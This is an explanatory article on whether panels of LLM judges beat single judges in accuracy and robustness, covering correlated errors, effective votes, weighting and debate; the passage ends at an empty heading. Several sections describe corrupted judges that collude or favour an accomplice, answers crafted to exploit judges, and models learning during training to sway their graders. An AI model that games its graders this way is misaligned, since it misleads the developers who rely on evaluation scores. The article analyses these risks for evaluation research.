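# Do multi-agent LLM judges improve accuracy as well as robustness to manipulation?

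## What judge panels do, and how accuracy differs from robustness

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that evaluates text, usually text written by another language model. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and costly, and because older automatic measures, which mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, match human opinion poorly on open-ended tasks. A panel is a set of judges that evaluate the same item, plus a method for combining their verdicts into one.

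The case for judge panels is like the case for having two examiners mark a thesis, where one examiner's lapse should do less harm because the other has read the same pages. A panel might have two separate advantages, and having one doesn't imply having the other. It might be more accurate than a good judge working alone. It might also be robust, meaning that it keeps judging correctly when some of its members malfunction or somebody tries to manipulate the result.

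### Verdicts and references

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) describes a judge as a language model plus a rubric plus a parser. The rubric is the written instruction that names the qualities to score and sets the scale and output format. The parser is a short program that extracts the score from the model's text. When the model refuses or garbles its output, a parser often substitutes a fixed value such as zero, which the panel then counts as a real score.

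In pointwise judging, the model sees one answer and gives it a score, say from 1 to 10, or a label such as "correct". In pairwise judging, it sees two answers and picks the better one. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) adds a listwise setting, where the judge ranks more than two candidates. Pairwise verdicts suit collecting preferences, as *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes, while grading a student's solution calls for an absolute score. If the judge may not know the facts, the evaluator can supply a correct answer, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls reference-guided scoring.

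Researchers measure a judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with human ratings, or with an answer key when the question has one right answer. When the judge chooses between two answers, the usual measure is how often its choice matches the reference. When it gives scores, the measure is often their correlation with human ratings. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) uses both. Agreement and correlation are not interchangeable, because a judge that scores every answer two points too high can correlate perfectly with human ratings and still be wrong on every item.

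The reference labels used to measure accuracy may also be unreliable. Acharya and colleagues distinguish an answer's true quality, which nobody observes, from its reference label, which may come from an expert, several pooled annotators or another model. When the labels come from another model, "accuracy" means only agreement with that model.

### Three designs and one item

Suppose a school quiz includes the question of why winter in Norway is colder than summer. A language model answers that the Earth's axis is tilted, so the winter sun is lower and the days are shorter, but adds that the Earth is also farther from the sun in winter. This last claim is false, since the Earth is nearest the sun in early January. On the scale in *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 7 to 9 means mostly correct with minor omissions, 4 to 6 means mixed or partly correct, and 1 to 3 means mostly wrong. Suppose human graders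 settle on 6, and three LLM judges give different scores: A gives 5, B gives 6, and C gives 9 because it missed the false claim.

**Independent judges and a formula.** The judges never see each other's work, and an aggregation rule combines their verdicts. The mean of 5, 6 and 9 is about 6.7; the median, the middle value, is 6. When judges give labels instead of scores, the natural rule is a majority vote. In *SLMJury* (2026), the panel returns any label that at least two of its three judges choose, and otherwise returns "undefined". The formula needs no further call to a model, and persuasive text can't influence it directly. But the judges' reasons don't affect the result either, so C's 9 counts the same whether or not C checked the astronomy.

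In **revision**, the judges first score alone, then see their peers' verdicts, with or without the reasons, and may change their own. C might read A's remark about January and drop from 9 to 6, making the panel's scores 5, 6 and 6. But A and B might instead read C's fluent praise and both move up to 8. All three judges would then call the answer mostly correct, and the panel would be further from the human graders than before. When judges exchange reasons over repeated rounds, the procedure becomes a debate.

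Panels that let judges revise their verdicts usually still combine them with a fixed rule. In the debating version of *SLMJury*, three judges debate until they agree or have completed five rounds, and the majority label decides if they still differ. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) gives its three agents different roles (a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert), lets each revise once after seeing the others' arguments, and applies a fixed rule to the final verdicts. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) calls this last step the resolution. Some debates have no vote. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pair one judge with a critic whose prompt encourages it to disagree. The judge may revise or keep its verdict, and its final verdict is the system's.

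A **meta-judge** is a further language model that reads the question, the answer and the verdicts of A, B and C, and then decides. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, explain that a meta-judge evaluates other judges' evaluations rather than the answers themselves, looking for bias, inconsistency or error. Ma and colleagues distinguish two modes. In "Select", the meta-judge picks the best verdict from the pool, such as B's 6. In "Conclude", it reads all the verdicts and writes its own, which could contain a score that none of the judges gave.

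A meta-judge can adopt the verdict of a lone dissenting judge, which a majority vote never does. That verdict may be right or wrong, and because the meta-judge is itself a language model, its own noise and biases affect the decision.

Builders can also combine the designs in sequence. In *JudgePanel* (2026), the judges first evaluate independently and discuss only if they disagree. If discussion doesn't resolve the disagreement, a final judge receives the full history.

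### Two properties that can come apart

Accuracy is how closely a panel's verdicts match a trusted reference when no one is manipulating the panel. The relevant baseline is the best single judge, the panel's most accurate member working alone. A three-judge panel that beats its members' average accuracy but not the best judge's uses three times the computation to produce less accurate verdicts than that judge would alone.

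Robustness is how little a panel's accuracy falls when some of its judges, or the answers they read, have been manipulated. Because it measures only the difference between accuracy with and without manipulation, a panel can be robust without being accurate. For example, a panel that gives every answer a 5 is perfectly robust, since neither a hostile judge nor a cleverly written answer can change its score. But it is useless because it gives a correct explanation and gibberish the same mark.

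In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set two requirements for a judge. Its verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, such as a change of formatting, and should change when an edit alters that quality, such as one that stretches a claim beyond its evidence. Let $S$ be the probability that the verdict stays the same under the first kind of edit, and $R$ the probability that it changes under the second. A judge that always gives the same verdict has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$. Chen and colleagues prove that every combination of $S$ and $R$ is possible, so neither can be inferred from the other. Even a judge with a high $R$ can be inaccurate, since its verdict can change in the wrong direction.

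The same oddity appears in statistics, where an estimate's breakdown point is usually defined as the share of bad data that is enough to push it beyond all bounds. Oja (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, observes that under this definition a constant estimate can never break down. He then considers definitions that fix this, including one under which an estimate has failed once it no longer depends on the good data.

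Less extreme cases are more likely to mislead in practice. Suppose one panel agrees with the reference on 90% of items normally and 70% under some attack, while another drops from 65% to 64%. The second panel is more robust by definition, but the first is still the better choice for anyone expecting that attack because it remains more accurate. Any reported loss in accuracy should therefore be accompanied by the accuracies with and without the attack.

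### Sources of error

It helps to write an honest judge's score as a sum. For judge $i$ and a given answer,

$$s_i = q + b + g_i + e_i,$$

where $q$ is the answer's true quality, $b$ a bias that all the judges share, $g_i$ the leaning of this particular judge, and $e_i$ random noise. The mean of $K$ judges is then $q + b + \bar g + \bar e$, with bars for averages across the panel.

Averaging handles random noise well. The same judge can give the same answer a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next. If these errors are independent, the variance of the average of $K$ judges' errors shrinks as $1/K$, so using four judges halves the typical size of the error. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, separates the stability of one judge across repeated runs from agreement between judges. This distinction matters because rerunning a lenient judge makes the estimate of its score more precise without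 making it less lenient. Offsetting that leniency requires other judges with different leanings.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, work this out for a panel of $K$ judges drawn at random from a pool of $K_{\text{tot}}$. If $\sigma_\gamma^2$ is the variance of the leanings in the pool, they contribute

$$\frac{\sigma_\gamma^2}{K}\cdot\frac{K_{\text{tot}}-K}{K_{\text{tot}}-1}$$

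to the variance of the panel's mean score, which falls to zero once the whole pool takes part. The zero is less impressive than it looks. Zhu and colleagues measure each leaning relative to the pool's own mean, so the leanings cancel by construction, and whatever the pool has in common remains in that mean.

That common part is the shared bias $b$, and averaging does not reduce it. If A, B and C all overrate long answers by a point, so does their mean, and adding more judges with the same bias, even fifty, would not help. Errors can also be partly correlated, falling anywhere between independent noise and a fully shared bias, so that judges tend to fail on the same items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, trace these correlated errors to similar training and conclude that consensus among such judges is weaker evidence than it appears.

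The sum does not describe a corrupted judge, whose verdict no longer depends on the answer's quality in the intended way. The cause may be a fault, like the parser that turns every refusal into a zero, or an attack. A Byzantine judge is a corrupted judge that may report anything, including the most damaging score possible. The term comes from distributed computing. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) allows such a judge to give full marks to an accomplice's answer and zero to everyone else's, stay silent, send different messages to different recipients, or collude. A judge that is not corrupted counts as honest, even if it is badly wrong.

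Averaging reduces a corrupted judge's influence but doesn't remove it. If C reports 1 where an honest reading would have given 6, the three-judge panel's mean drops by five thirds of a point. In a panel of thirty, the same false score would lower the mean by only a sixth of a point, but if a third of the thirty judges were corrupted in this way, the drop would again be five thirds. The damage depends on the share of judges who are corrupted, so a larger panel with the same share is no safer on average. Taking the median limits the damage as long as honest judges form a majority. Without an honest majority, no formula helps unless there is further information, because, as Acharya and colleagues point out, a corrupted majority can imitate any verdicts it likes.

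This arithmetic applies only to independent judges. If judges revise their scores after reading one another's comments and scores, a corrupted judge may also change the other judges' scores. If the panel uses a meta-judge, a single model reads all the judges' output. Acharya and colleagues analyze plain averaging and leave open whether panels that interact fail in the same way.

The remaining source of error is the answer itself. An author who wants a high score can write to exploit the judges' weaknesses instead of to answer the question. Because all the judges read the same text, this can mislead even an honest panel. If the trick works on every judge, it acts like a shared bias on that one item, and neither the mean nor the median protects against it. If the judges have different weaknesses and only a minority are swayed, the others can outvote them when the panel takes the median. Making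 the judges more varied therefore helps in a way that adding near-copies of the same judge does not.

### Why each question needs its own evidence

An experiment on accuracy runs the panel and its best member on untouched items and compares both with the reference answers. It includes no corrupted judge, so it can't show how one would affect the panel. An experiment on robustness adds the manipulation and measures how much accuracy falls. Unless it also compares the panel's accuracy on untouched items with that of the best single judge, an inaccurate panel can still do well. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) makes a similar distinction by measuring the validity of judgments, resistance to bias and the independence of errors as separate components of reliability, which a single accuracy score would combine.

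A change to a panel can improve accuracy while reducing robustness, or the reverse. When judges' errors are normally distributed, the mean of their scores is a better estimate than the median, which discards information. When one judge in five is corrupted, that loss may be worth accepting because a single judge has limited influence on the median. Similarly, letting judges read each other's reasons allows a careful judge to correct a careless one, but it also gives a corrupted judge a chance to persuade the others.

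How much a judge's bias matters depends on how its verdicts are used. On a leaderboard, which ranks models by score, a bias that raises every score equally doesn't change the ranking, but one that favours a particular style can. Zhu and colleagues note that competing models often score less than half a point apart. Developers who want a higher rank also have a motive to manipulate the judge.

In training, the judges' verdicts feed back into the model. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes graders at OpenAI as language models that read transcripts and produce scores that inform the reward. Random errors in such a reward largely average out over many examples, but training reinforces whatever the judges consistently overrate. The model can therefore learn to produce answers that sway the judges, even though nobody set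 out to attack them.

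## Nine independent judges and what their votes are worth

The mathematical case for panels dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet analyzed majority votes on yes-or-no questions. Suppose each voter is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. By Condorcet's jury theorem, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right if $p$ is above one half, and less likely if it is below. When $p$ is above one half, the probability of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows. Three judges who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time, and nine produce one 90% of the time.

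Judges with correlated errors violate the theorem's independence assumption. The theorem also assumes that all voters are equally accurate, so no judge is better than the others. Experiments are needed to show whether a panel of unequal, partly similar judges is more accurate than its best member.

### The 2024 panel of small judges

The best-known early result favoured panels. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed the Panel of LLM Evaluators (PoLL), made up of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5), and compared it with GPT-4, then the default judge. In the question-answering tests, each judge marked a model's answer correct or incorrect against a reference answer, and the panel returned the majority label. They measured agreement with human annotators by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

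The panel beat GPT-4 on all three single-step question sets, with a kappa of 0.763 against 0.627 on Natural Questions. It also came closer to the crowd's ranking of chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers (a correlation of 0.917 against 0.817). It cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4.

Part of the panel's lead over GPT-4 came from GPT-4's prompt. When Verga and colleagues told GPT-4 not to overthink the comparison with the reference, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, closing about 70% of the gap. The result still showed that three cheap models could replace one expensive one, but it was weaker evidence that voting itself adds accuracy, because GPT-4 was not on the panel.

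### Nine judges against their best member

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) examined that second question with a larger panel. The nine judges, all from 2024 or 2025, came from seven model families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3, and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge answered alone, and the majority decided.

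The questions came from ChaosNLI, a collection of language-inference items, each labeled by 100 people. In two of its datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally among items with high, moderate and low human agreement, and treated the most common human label as correct.

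On MNLI the panel was right on 72.0% of items and Qwen3-32B alone on 71.8%. On SNLI the panel reached 77.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone reached 84.2%. On AlphaNLI the panel reached 88.7% and its best member 91.2%. So adding the other eight judges made almost no difference on MNLI and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets. On MNLI, dropping any one of six judges would have improved the panel's accuracy, by as much as 1.3 points in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

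Classifying sentence pairs differs somewhat from grading another model's answer, so Kohli repeated the test on 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge chooses the better of two responses. The panel scored 92.7%, below the 95.5% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored alone.

### From shared mistakes to effective votes

Kohli measured how much the judges' mistakes overlapped by scoring each verdict 1 if wrong and 0 if correct, then computing the correlation between every pair of judges. On MNLI, the correlation averaged 0.391 across the 36 pairs, whereas independent judges would average about zero.

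That number converts into an equivalent number of independent judges. Suppose each of $K$ judges has error variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair has correlation $\bar\rho$. The variance of the panel's average error is then

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\left[K\sigma^2 + K(K-1)\bar\rho\,\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{K}\left[1+(K-1)\bar\rho\right].$$

An average over $n$ independent judges would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of votes:

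$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.18.$$

As $K$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\bar\rho$, here about 2.6, so adding judges with the same average correlation cannot raise the panel above that. Five of the nine judges already supply 1.96 effective votes on average. The figure was 2.35 on SNLI and 2.48 on AlphaNLI. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 judges on the same three tasks and found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes.

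The raw verdicts show how much the judges' errors overlap. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% under independence. Some of those failures may be due as much to the reference labels as to the judges, because 36 of the 51 items came from the third on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of the overlap, since the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label.

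Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli's most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603, while the two OpenAI models correlated at 0.437. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or base architecture, but also between models that are individually accurate, so a panel of the best available judges may share many of the same errors. Hossain and colleagues found that three models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right on 91% to 93% of RewardBench pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which leaves 1.41 effective votes among the three judges.

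A panel with a low $n_{\text{eff}}$ can still be accurate, because the formula describes how much the panel's average error varies, not how often the judges are right. Those three frontier judges reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote. A mixed panel of eleven, which added three Gemini models and five small open ones, had 3.83 effective votes but reached only 91.5%.

The effective number matters more directly for statistical claims. When ten judges compare two systems on 100 items, treating their 1,000 votes as independent observations can overstate the significance of the result. In one such comparison by Hossain and colleagues, this gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96, while treating each item as one observation gave 1.52. On one category of RewardBench, 28% of simulated comparisons were significant when votes were counted separately but not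 when each item counted once.

### What independent voting would have achieved

Kohli also estimated how accurate the nine judges would have been if their errors had been independent. The jury theorem can't supply this number directly, because the judges differ in accuracy and some questions have three possible labels. Kohli simulated it instead:

1. Sort the items into three difficulty groups by how much the human annotators disagreed.
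2. For each judge and each group, tabulate how often the judge gives each label when a given label is correct. This table is called a confusion matrix.
3. For each item, draw nine votes at random from the nine matching tables, each draw independent of the others, and take the majority.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and record how often the majority is right.

The simulated panel was right on 94.0% of MNLI items, 91.7% of SNLI items and 96.3% of AlphaNLI items. The real panel's accuracy was lower by 22.0, 14.0 and 7.6 points, respectively.

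The simulation assumes that judges' errors are independent once the correct label and the difficulty group are known. This is a strong assumption because there are only three groups and human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what models find hard. Suppose a group contains two kinds of item in equal numbers, and the judges vote independently on each item, with every judge right 95% of the time on one kind and 45% on the other. Each judge's average accuracy is 70%, so the simulation would predict a correct majority of nine about 90% of the time. The real figure would be about 69%, because the majority is nearly always right on the easy items and usually wrong on the hard ones.

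So the shortfall comes partly from errors with a common cause, such as a misconception learned from the same text, and partly from differences in difficulty that the groups fail to capture. Using ten difficulty groups instead of three raised the share of the MNLI shortfall that difficulty explains from 6.8% to 13.5%, and finer measures might raise it further. The cause makes little difference to someone using the panel's vote, since a majority vote fails wherever most judges fail. But 94% is better read as a measure of how far these judges are from independence than as a target that a better rule could reach.

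### Weighting the votes

A majority vote counts the best and worst judges equally. Kohli tried three methods of giving better judges more weight.

Dawid-Skene, a method from 1979, doesn't require known correct labels. It starts with a provisional label for each item, uses these labels to estimate each judge's confusion matrix, uses the matrices to improve the labels, and repeats until the estimates settle. The method assumes that judges err independently given the true label. When several judges share a mistake, it can overestimate their reliability and underestimate that of the judge who was right.

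Accuracy weighting uses correct labels to weight each judge by its accuracy on items held out from the test. The third method also uses labels, to give less weight to judges whose errors overlap with the others'. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts in Kohli's tests.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
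| Dawid-Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Accuracy weighting | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Correlation-based weights | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Kohli reports that established methods close at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the simulated independent panel. This figure comes from Dawid-Skene on AlphaNLI and excludes the correlation-based weights, which Kohli considered unstable. Those weights closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI.

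The table only partly supports Kohli's conclusion that the bottleneck is the judges and not the aggregation rule. Using the best judge alone is also a weighting rule, since it gives one judge all the weight, and on SNLI it closes almost half of the gap. Accuracy weighting fails there because judges whose accuracies differ by several points still get nearly equal weights, so the other eight can easily outvote the best one. No rule came near the independent ideal, but much more unequal weights would have helped on three of the four datasets.

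### Which judge the panel has to beat

PoLL's success and Kohli's negative result look contradictory. Kohli attributes the difference to Verga and colleagues comparing their panel with the average individual judge, which a panel beats easily. In fact, they mainly compared it with GPT-4, but they also published the scores of all three panel members, from which the other baselines can be calculated. The table gives the panel's lead in kappa over each baseline.

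| Question set | Lead over GPT-4 | Lead over average member | Lead over best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | +0.136 | +0.027 | +0.014 |
| TriviaQA | +0.065 | +0.021 | +0.004 |
| HotpotQA | +0.037 | +0.027 | −0.006 |

PoLL, the panel of Verga and colleagues, narrowly beat its best member on two sets and narrowly lost to it on the third. It also beat its best member on Chatbot Arena, with a correlation of 0.917 against 0.883. Using the best member as the baseline shrinks PoLL's advantage a great deal but doesn't remove it.

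The rest of the difference probably lies in how evenly matched the judges were. In a panel of three that gives yes-or-no verdicts, the majority overrules the best judge only when both of the others disagree with it. If the best judge has accuracy $p_1$ and errors are independent, overruling it does more good than harm when

$$\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}\cdot\frac{p_3}{1-p_3} > \frac{p_1}{1-p_1}.$$

A majority vote that includes two judges who are each right 70% of the time is therefore more accurate than the third judge alone if the third is right less than about 84% of the time. A third judge who is right 90% of the time does better alone. The threshold is lower if the two weaker judges tend to make the same mistakes. PoLL's results fit this pattern. On Natural Questions, its members had similar kappas (0.726 to 0.749), and voting helped. On HotpotQA, Haiku's kappa was 0.040 higher than the next-best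 member's, and voting hurt slightly.

Voting also adds little when the judges are level but make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* tested open models of up to 14 billion parameters on whether a solution was correct, with 64,824 judgments per configuration. From the five most accurate judges it formed all ten possible panels of three. The best panel reached 89.61%, just 0.06 points above Phi-4 alone, while the others went as low as 88.82%. With a standard error of about 0.12 points, and with the winner picked from ten, that is no evidence of a gain. (Debate among judges did worse still, losing accuracy in every configuration.)

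### Medians, substitutions and trained combinations

A panel that scores on a scale can take the median instead of a majority vote. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, computed the median verdict of GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of human-rated items. The median never beat the most accurate judge they compared it with, which was usually Gemini. The comparison favours that judge because they picked it using the same items.

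The largest loss, 12.8 points, came on essays by language learners. Gemini matched the human level on about 30% of those ratings. The other two judges matched it on about 15%, and nearly all their scores were too low, so the median of the three was usually too low as well.

Choosing panel members more carefully may improve accuracy a little. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. Accuracy rose by 0.10 to 1.10 points, even though the new judges ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy and the ones they replaced ranked in the top six. Adding a weaker judge with different errors helped more than keeping a stronger judge who made the same errors as the rest of the panel. But the search used the correct labels and compared panels only with other panels, so it doesn't show that the improved panels would beat the best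 single judge.

The most encouraging results come from combination rules trained on labelled examples. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, kept each judge's full probability distribution over the possible scores, so that a confident 4 counts differently from a hesitant one. A small trained network assigns judge $j$ a weight $\alpha_j$ that depends on the item, and the combined probability of score $k$ is proportional to

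$$\prod_j \left(p^{(j)}_k\right)^{\alpha_j/T},$$

where $p^{(j)}_k$ is the probability that judge $j$ gives to that score and $T$, set to 0.7, sharpens the result. The six judges were open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

Across ten combinations of dataset and score scale, this rule reached an average rank correlation of 0.383 with human scores, compared with 0.304 for equal weights and 0.341 for the best single judge. The gain over equal weights is clear, but the gain over the best judge could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.007 to 0.088. Liu and colleagues then added six combinations without changing the method. Over all sixteen, the rule beat the best judge by an average of 0.039 and did better in twelve, with a two-sided $p$-value of 0.018. That is fairly good evidence of a modest gain, though some of the sixteen share the same underlying items, which makes the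 $p$-value smaller than it should be.

A related experiment supports the same conclusion. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a model to choose among the answers of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The trained model beat the strongest of the three by 4.6 points and a majority vote by 8.1, so the vote scored 3.5 points below the strongest model. The three models were answering questions rather than judging answers, and the test used only 200 questions from each of four benchmarks.

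Training doesn't always produce a better rule than majority voting. Hossain and colleagues built a selector that uses 100 labelled examples to choose among four ways of filtering or combining votes. On eight new factuality datasets, the selector chose the plain majority vote every time.

### Finding the best judge without labels

The best single judge is a demanding baseline partly because it changes from task to task, so nobody knows in advance which judge it is. Among Kohli's nine judges, Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Phi-4, the most accurate judge of correctness in *SLMJury*, ranked ninth of sixteen at scoring conversations.

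Reputation is also a poor way to identify the best judge. GPT-4 was the most capable model in PoLL's experiments, but with its original prompt it agreed with people less than every panel member did on two of the three question sets. Agreement with other judges doesn't identify the best one either. On MNLI, the errors of DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large 3 overlapped most with the rest of the panel's, and both were less accurate than Qwen3-32B. The same weakness undermines Dawid-Skene, which relies only on agreement between judges.

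Majority voting protects against a bad choice of judge, even when it can't improve on the best one. This is useful to someone with no labels, who would otherwise have to pick a single judge more or less blindly. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, 4.5 points below their majority vote, and GPT-4o alone scored 64.6%.

A modest number of labels is enough to detect a large difference in accuracy between judges. With 200 labelled items, the measured difference between two judges near 80% accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points if their errors correlate as Kohli's did. Correlation makes judges easier to compare because they tend to get the same items wrong. A sample of this size would usually reveal a lead of 6.5 points, the best judge's margin over the panel on SNLI. It would not reveal a lead of a fraction of a point, but choosing the wrong judge would then lose very little accuracy.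 Anyone who can afford those labels should also test the panel's majority vote, and keep paying for nine judges only if it beats the best single judge.

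## Debate between judges and its effect on accuracy

Debate might correct a mistake that a vote can't, one that most of the judges make, because a judge that reads its peers' reasons could find the error it overlooked. *ChatEval* (2023), an early paper making this case, had a team of language models discuss answers before evaluating them. On two benchmarks, the team's verdicts matched human assessments better than those of single-judge methods. The judges needed different role prompts, and giving them all the same role could make the results worse. Ruosen Li, Teerth Patel and Xinya Du made a similar claim in the title of their 2023 paper, *Peer Rank and Discussion Improve Large Language Model Based Evaluations*.

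If a panel of debating judges is more accurate than a single judge, the extra votes alone might explain the gain. Measuring what the debate adds requires comparing the panel's accuracy after the debate with the accuracy of a vote the same judges take beforehand.

### Rescued and spoiled verdicts

Debate can change a panel's accuracy in only two ways. It can rescue a wrong verdict or spoil a right one. Let $a$ be the share of items that the panel's first vote gets right, $r$ the share of wrong verdicts that debate rescues, and $s$ the share of right verdicts that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

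$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,s.$$

Debate can lower a panel's accuracy even when it corrects wrong verdicts at a higher rate than it reverses right ones. Suppose a panel's first vote is right on 80 of 100 items. If debate corrects 6 of the 20 wrong verdicts (30%) and reverses 8 of the 80 right ones (10%), the panel ends with 78 right.

Debate improves accuracy only if the ratio of the rescue rate to the spoil rate, $r/s$, exceeds $a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the panel's starting accuracy. The rescue rate must be more than 1.5 times the spoil rate for a panel that starts at 60%, 4 times for one at 80%, and 9 times for one at 90%. At the rates in the example, debate would raise a panel's accuracy from 60% to 66%. If those rates stayed the same in every round, any panel's accuracy would approach $r/(r+s)$, or 75%, regardless of where it started.

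Shared errors lower the rescue rate because when every judge is wrong, none can supply the correct argument, although a judge may still find it on a second reading. On 51 of the 280 MNLI items that Kohli's panel got wrong, all the judges agreed on the wrong answer.

### Seven copies of one judge

The most direct case for debate comes from Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. Their panel works as follows:

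1. Seven judges each read the item alone, then write a few steps of reasoning and a verdict.
2. Each judge reads the item again, together with the verdicts and reasoning from the previous round. The prompt asks it to consider them but make its own assessment.
3. If all seven now agree, the debate ends. Otherwise they repeat step 2.
4. If they still disagree after ten rounds, the majority decides.

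All seven judges are copies of the same model, sampled with enough randomness that their answers differ. The "best single judge" is therefore one run of that model. Hu and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all from 2024 or early 2025. For items with images, they used Qwen's vision version and left out Llama.

In four of the six benchmarks, the judge picks the better of two responses. JudgeBench and LLMBar use text, while MLLM-Judge and JudgeAnything use images. In TruthfulQA, the judge picks the one true answer from three, and in the BIG-Bench subset it decides whether statements about sports are plausible. The table gives the accuracy after debate minus that of the first majority vote, in percentage points.

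| Benchmark | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench (sports) | +0.30 | −4.40 | −7.80 | +0.80 |
| JudgeBench | +2.10 | +0.16 | −1.94 | +1.93 |
| LLMBar | +1.00 | +3.59 | +2.33 | +4.08 |
| TruthfulQA | +1.47 | −3.88 | +1.40 | +2.29 |
| MLLM-Judge | +1.13 | −0.50 | n/a | +1.25 |
| JudgeAnything | 0.00 | −0.75 | n/a | +2.25 |

Debate beat the vote in 15 of the 22 comparisons, tied once and lost six times. The average change was only +0.3 points because the losses were larger than the typical gain. The averages also differed a lot by model. Gemini gained 2.1 points and Gemma 1.0, while Qwen lost 1.0 and Llama 1.5.

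Most of these differences are too small to trust individually. Hu and colleagues label their margins as standard errors, but the numbers match 95% margins, which are about twice as wide. For example, at 54.6% accuracy on JudgeBench's 620 pairs, the standard error is 2.0 points, but they report 3.9. Treating the two accuracies in each comparison as independent samples leaves only three of the 22 differences larger than twice their standard error. These are Gemini's gain on LLMBar and the losses of Llama and Qwen on BIG-Bench. Llama's loss is by far the clearest effect in the table. A test that compared results item by item would be more sensitive and might confirm some of the smaller gains.

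Gemini's LLMBar result is also a little less certain than its margin of error suggests. That margin implies about 1,200 verdicts, but Hu and colleagues describe a set of 419 items, so some verdicts probably concern the same item. Still, Gemini gained on all six benchmarks, which would be unusual if debate had no effect. On LLMBar, a single run was right 76.7% of the time, the vote 77.8% and the debate 81.8%, so debate added 4.0 of the 5.1 points gained over a single run.

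Hu and colleagues suggest that debate helps on complex tasks where judges initially disagree, and adds little on simple ones where they mostly agree. This may explain why the gains are small on BIG-Bench, but not why Llama lost 7.8 points there. Llama was right on 81.8% of items with voting and 74.0% with debate, below the 78.7% of a single run. Even if debate corrected none of the vote's errors, it must have changed about 9.5% of the vote's correct verdicts to wrong ones. If it corrected half of the errors, that share must have been about 21%.

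The format of the debate also affects accuracy. Hu and colleagues used Gemini to test an adversarial version, in which debaters argued opposite sides and a moderating judge decided. It was less accurate than the vote on all five benchmarks tested and less accurate than a single run on four. On JudgeAnything it scored 71.7%, ten points below a single run. They attribute this to the format giving the wrong side an equal chance to persuade the judge. Another variation passed on only the five most varied responses after each round, which raised accuracy over ordinary debate in 10 of the 22 comparisons and lowered it in 12.

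### The proof that debate beats a vote

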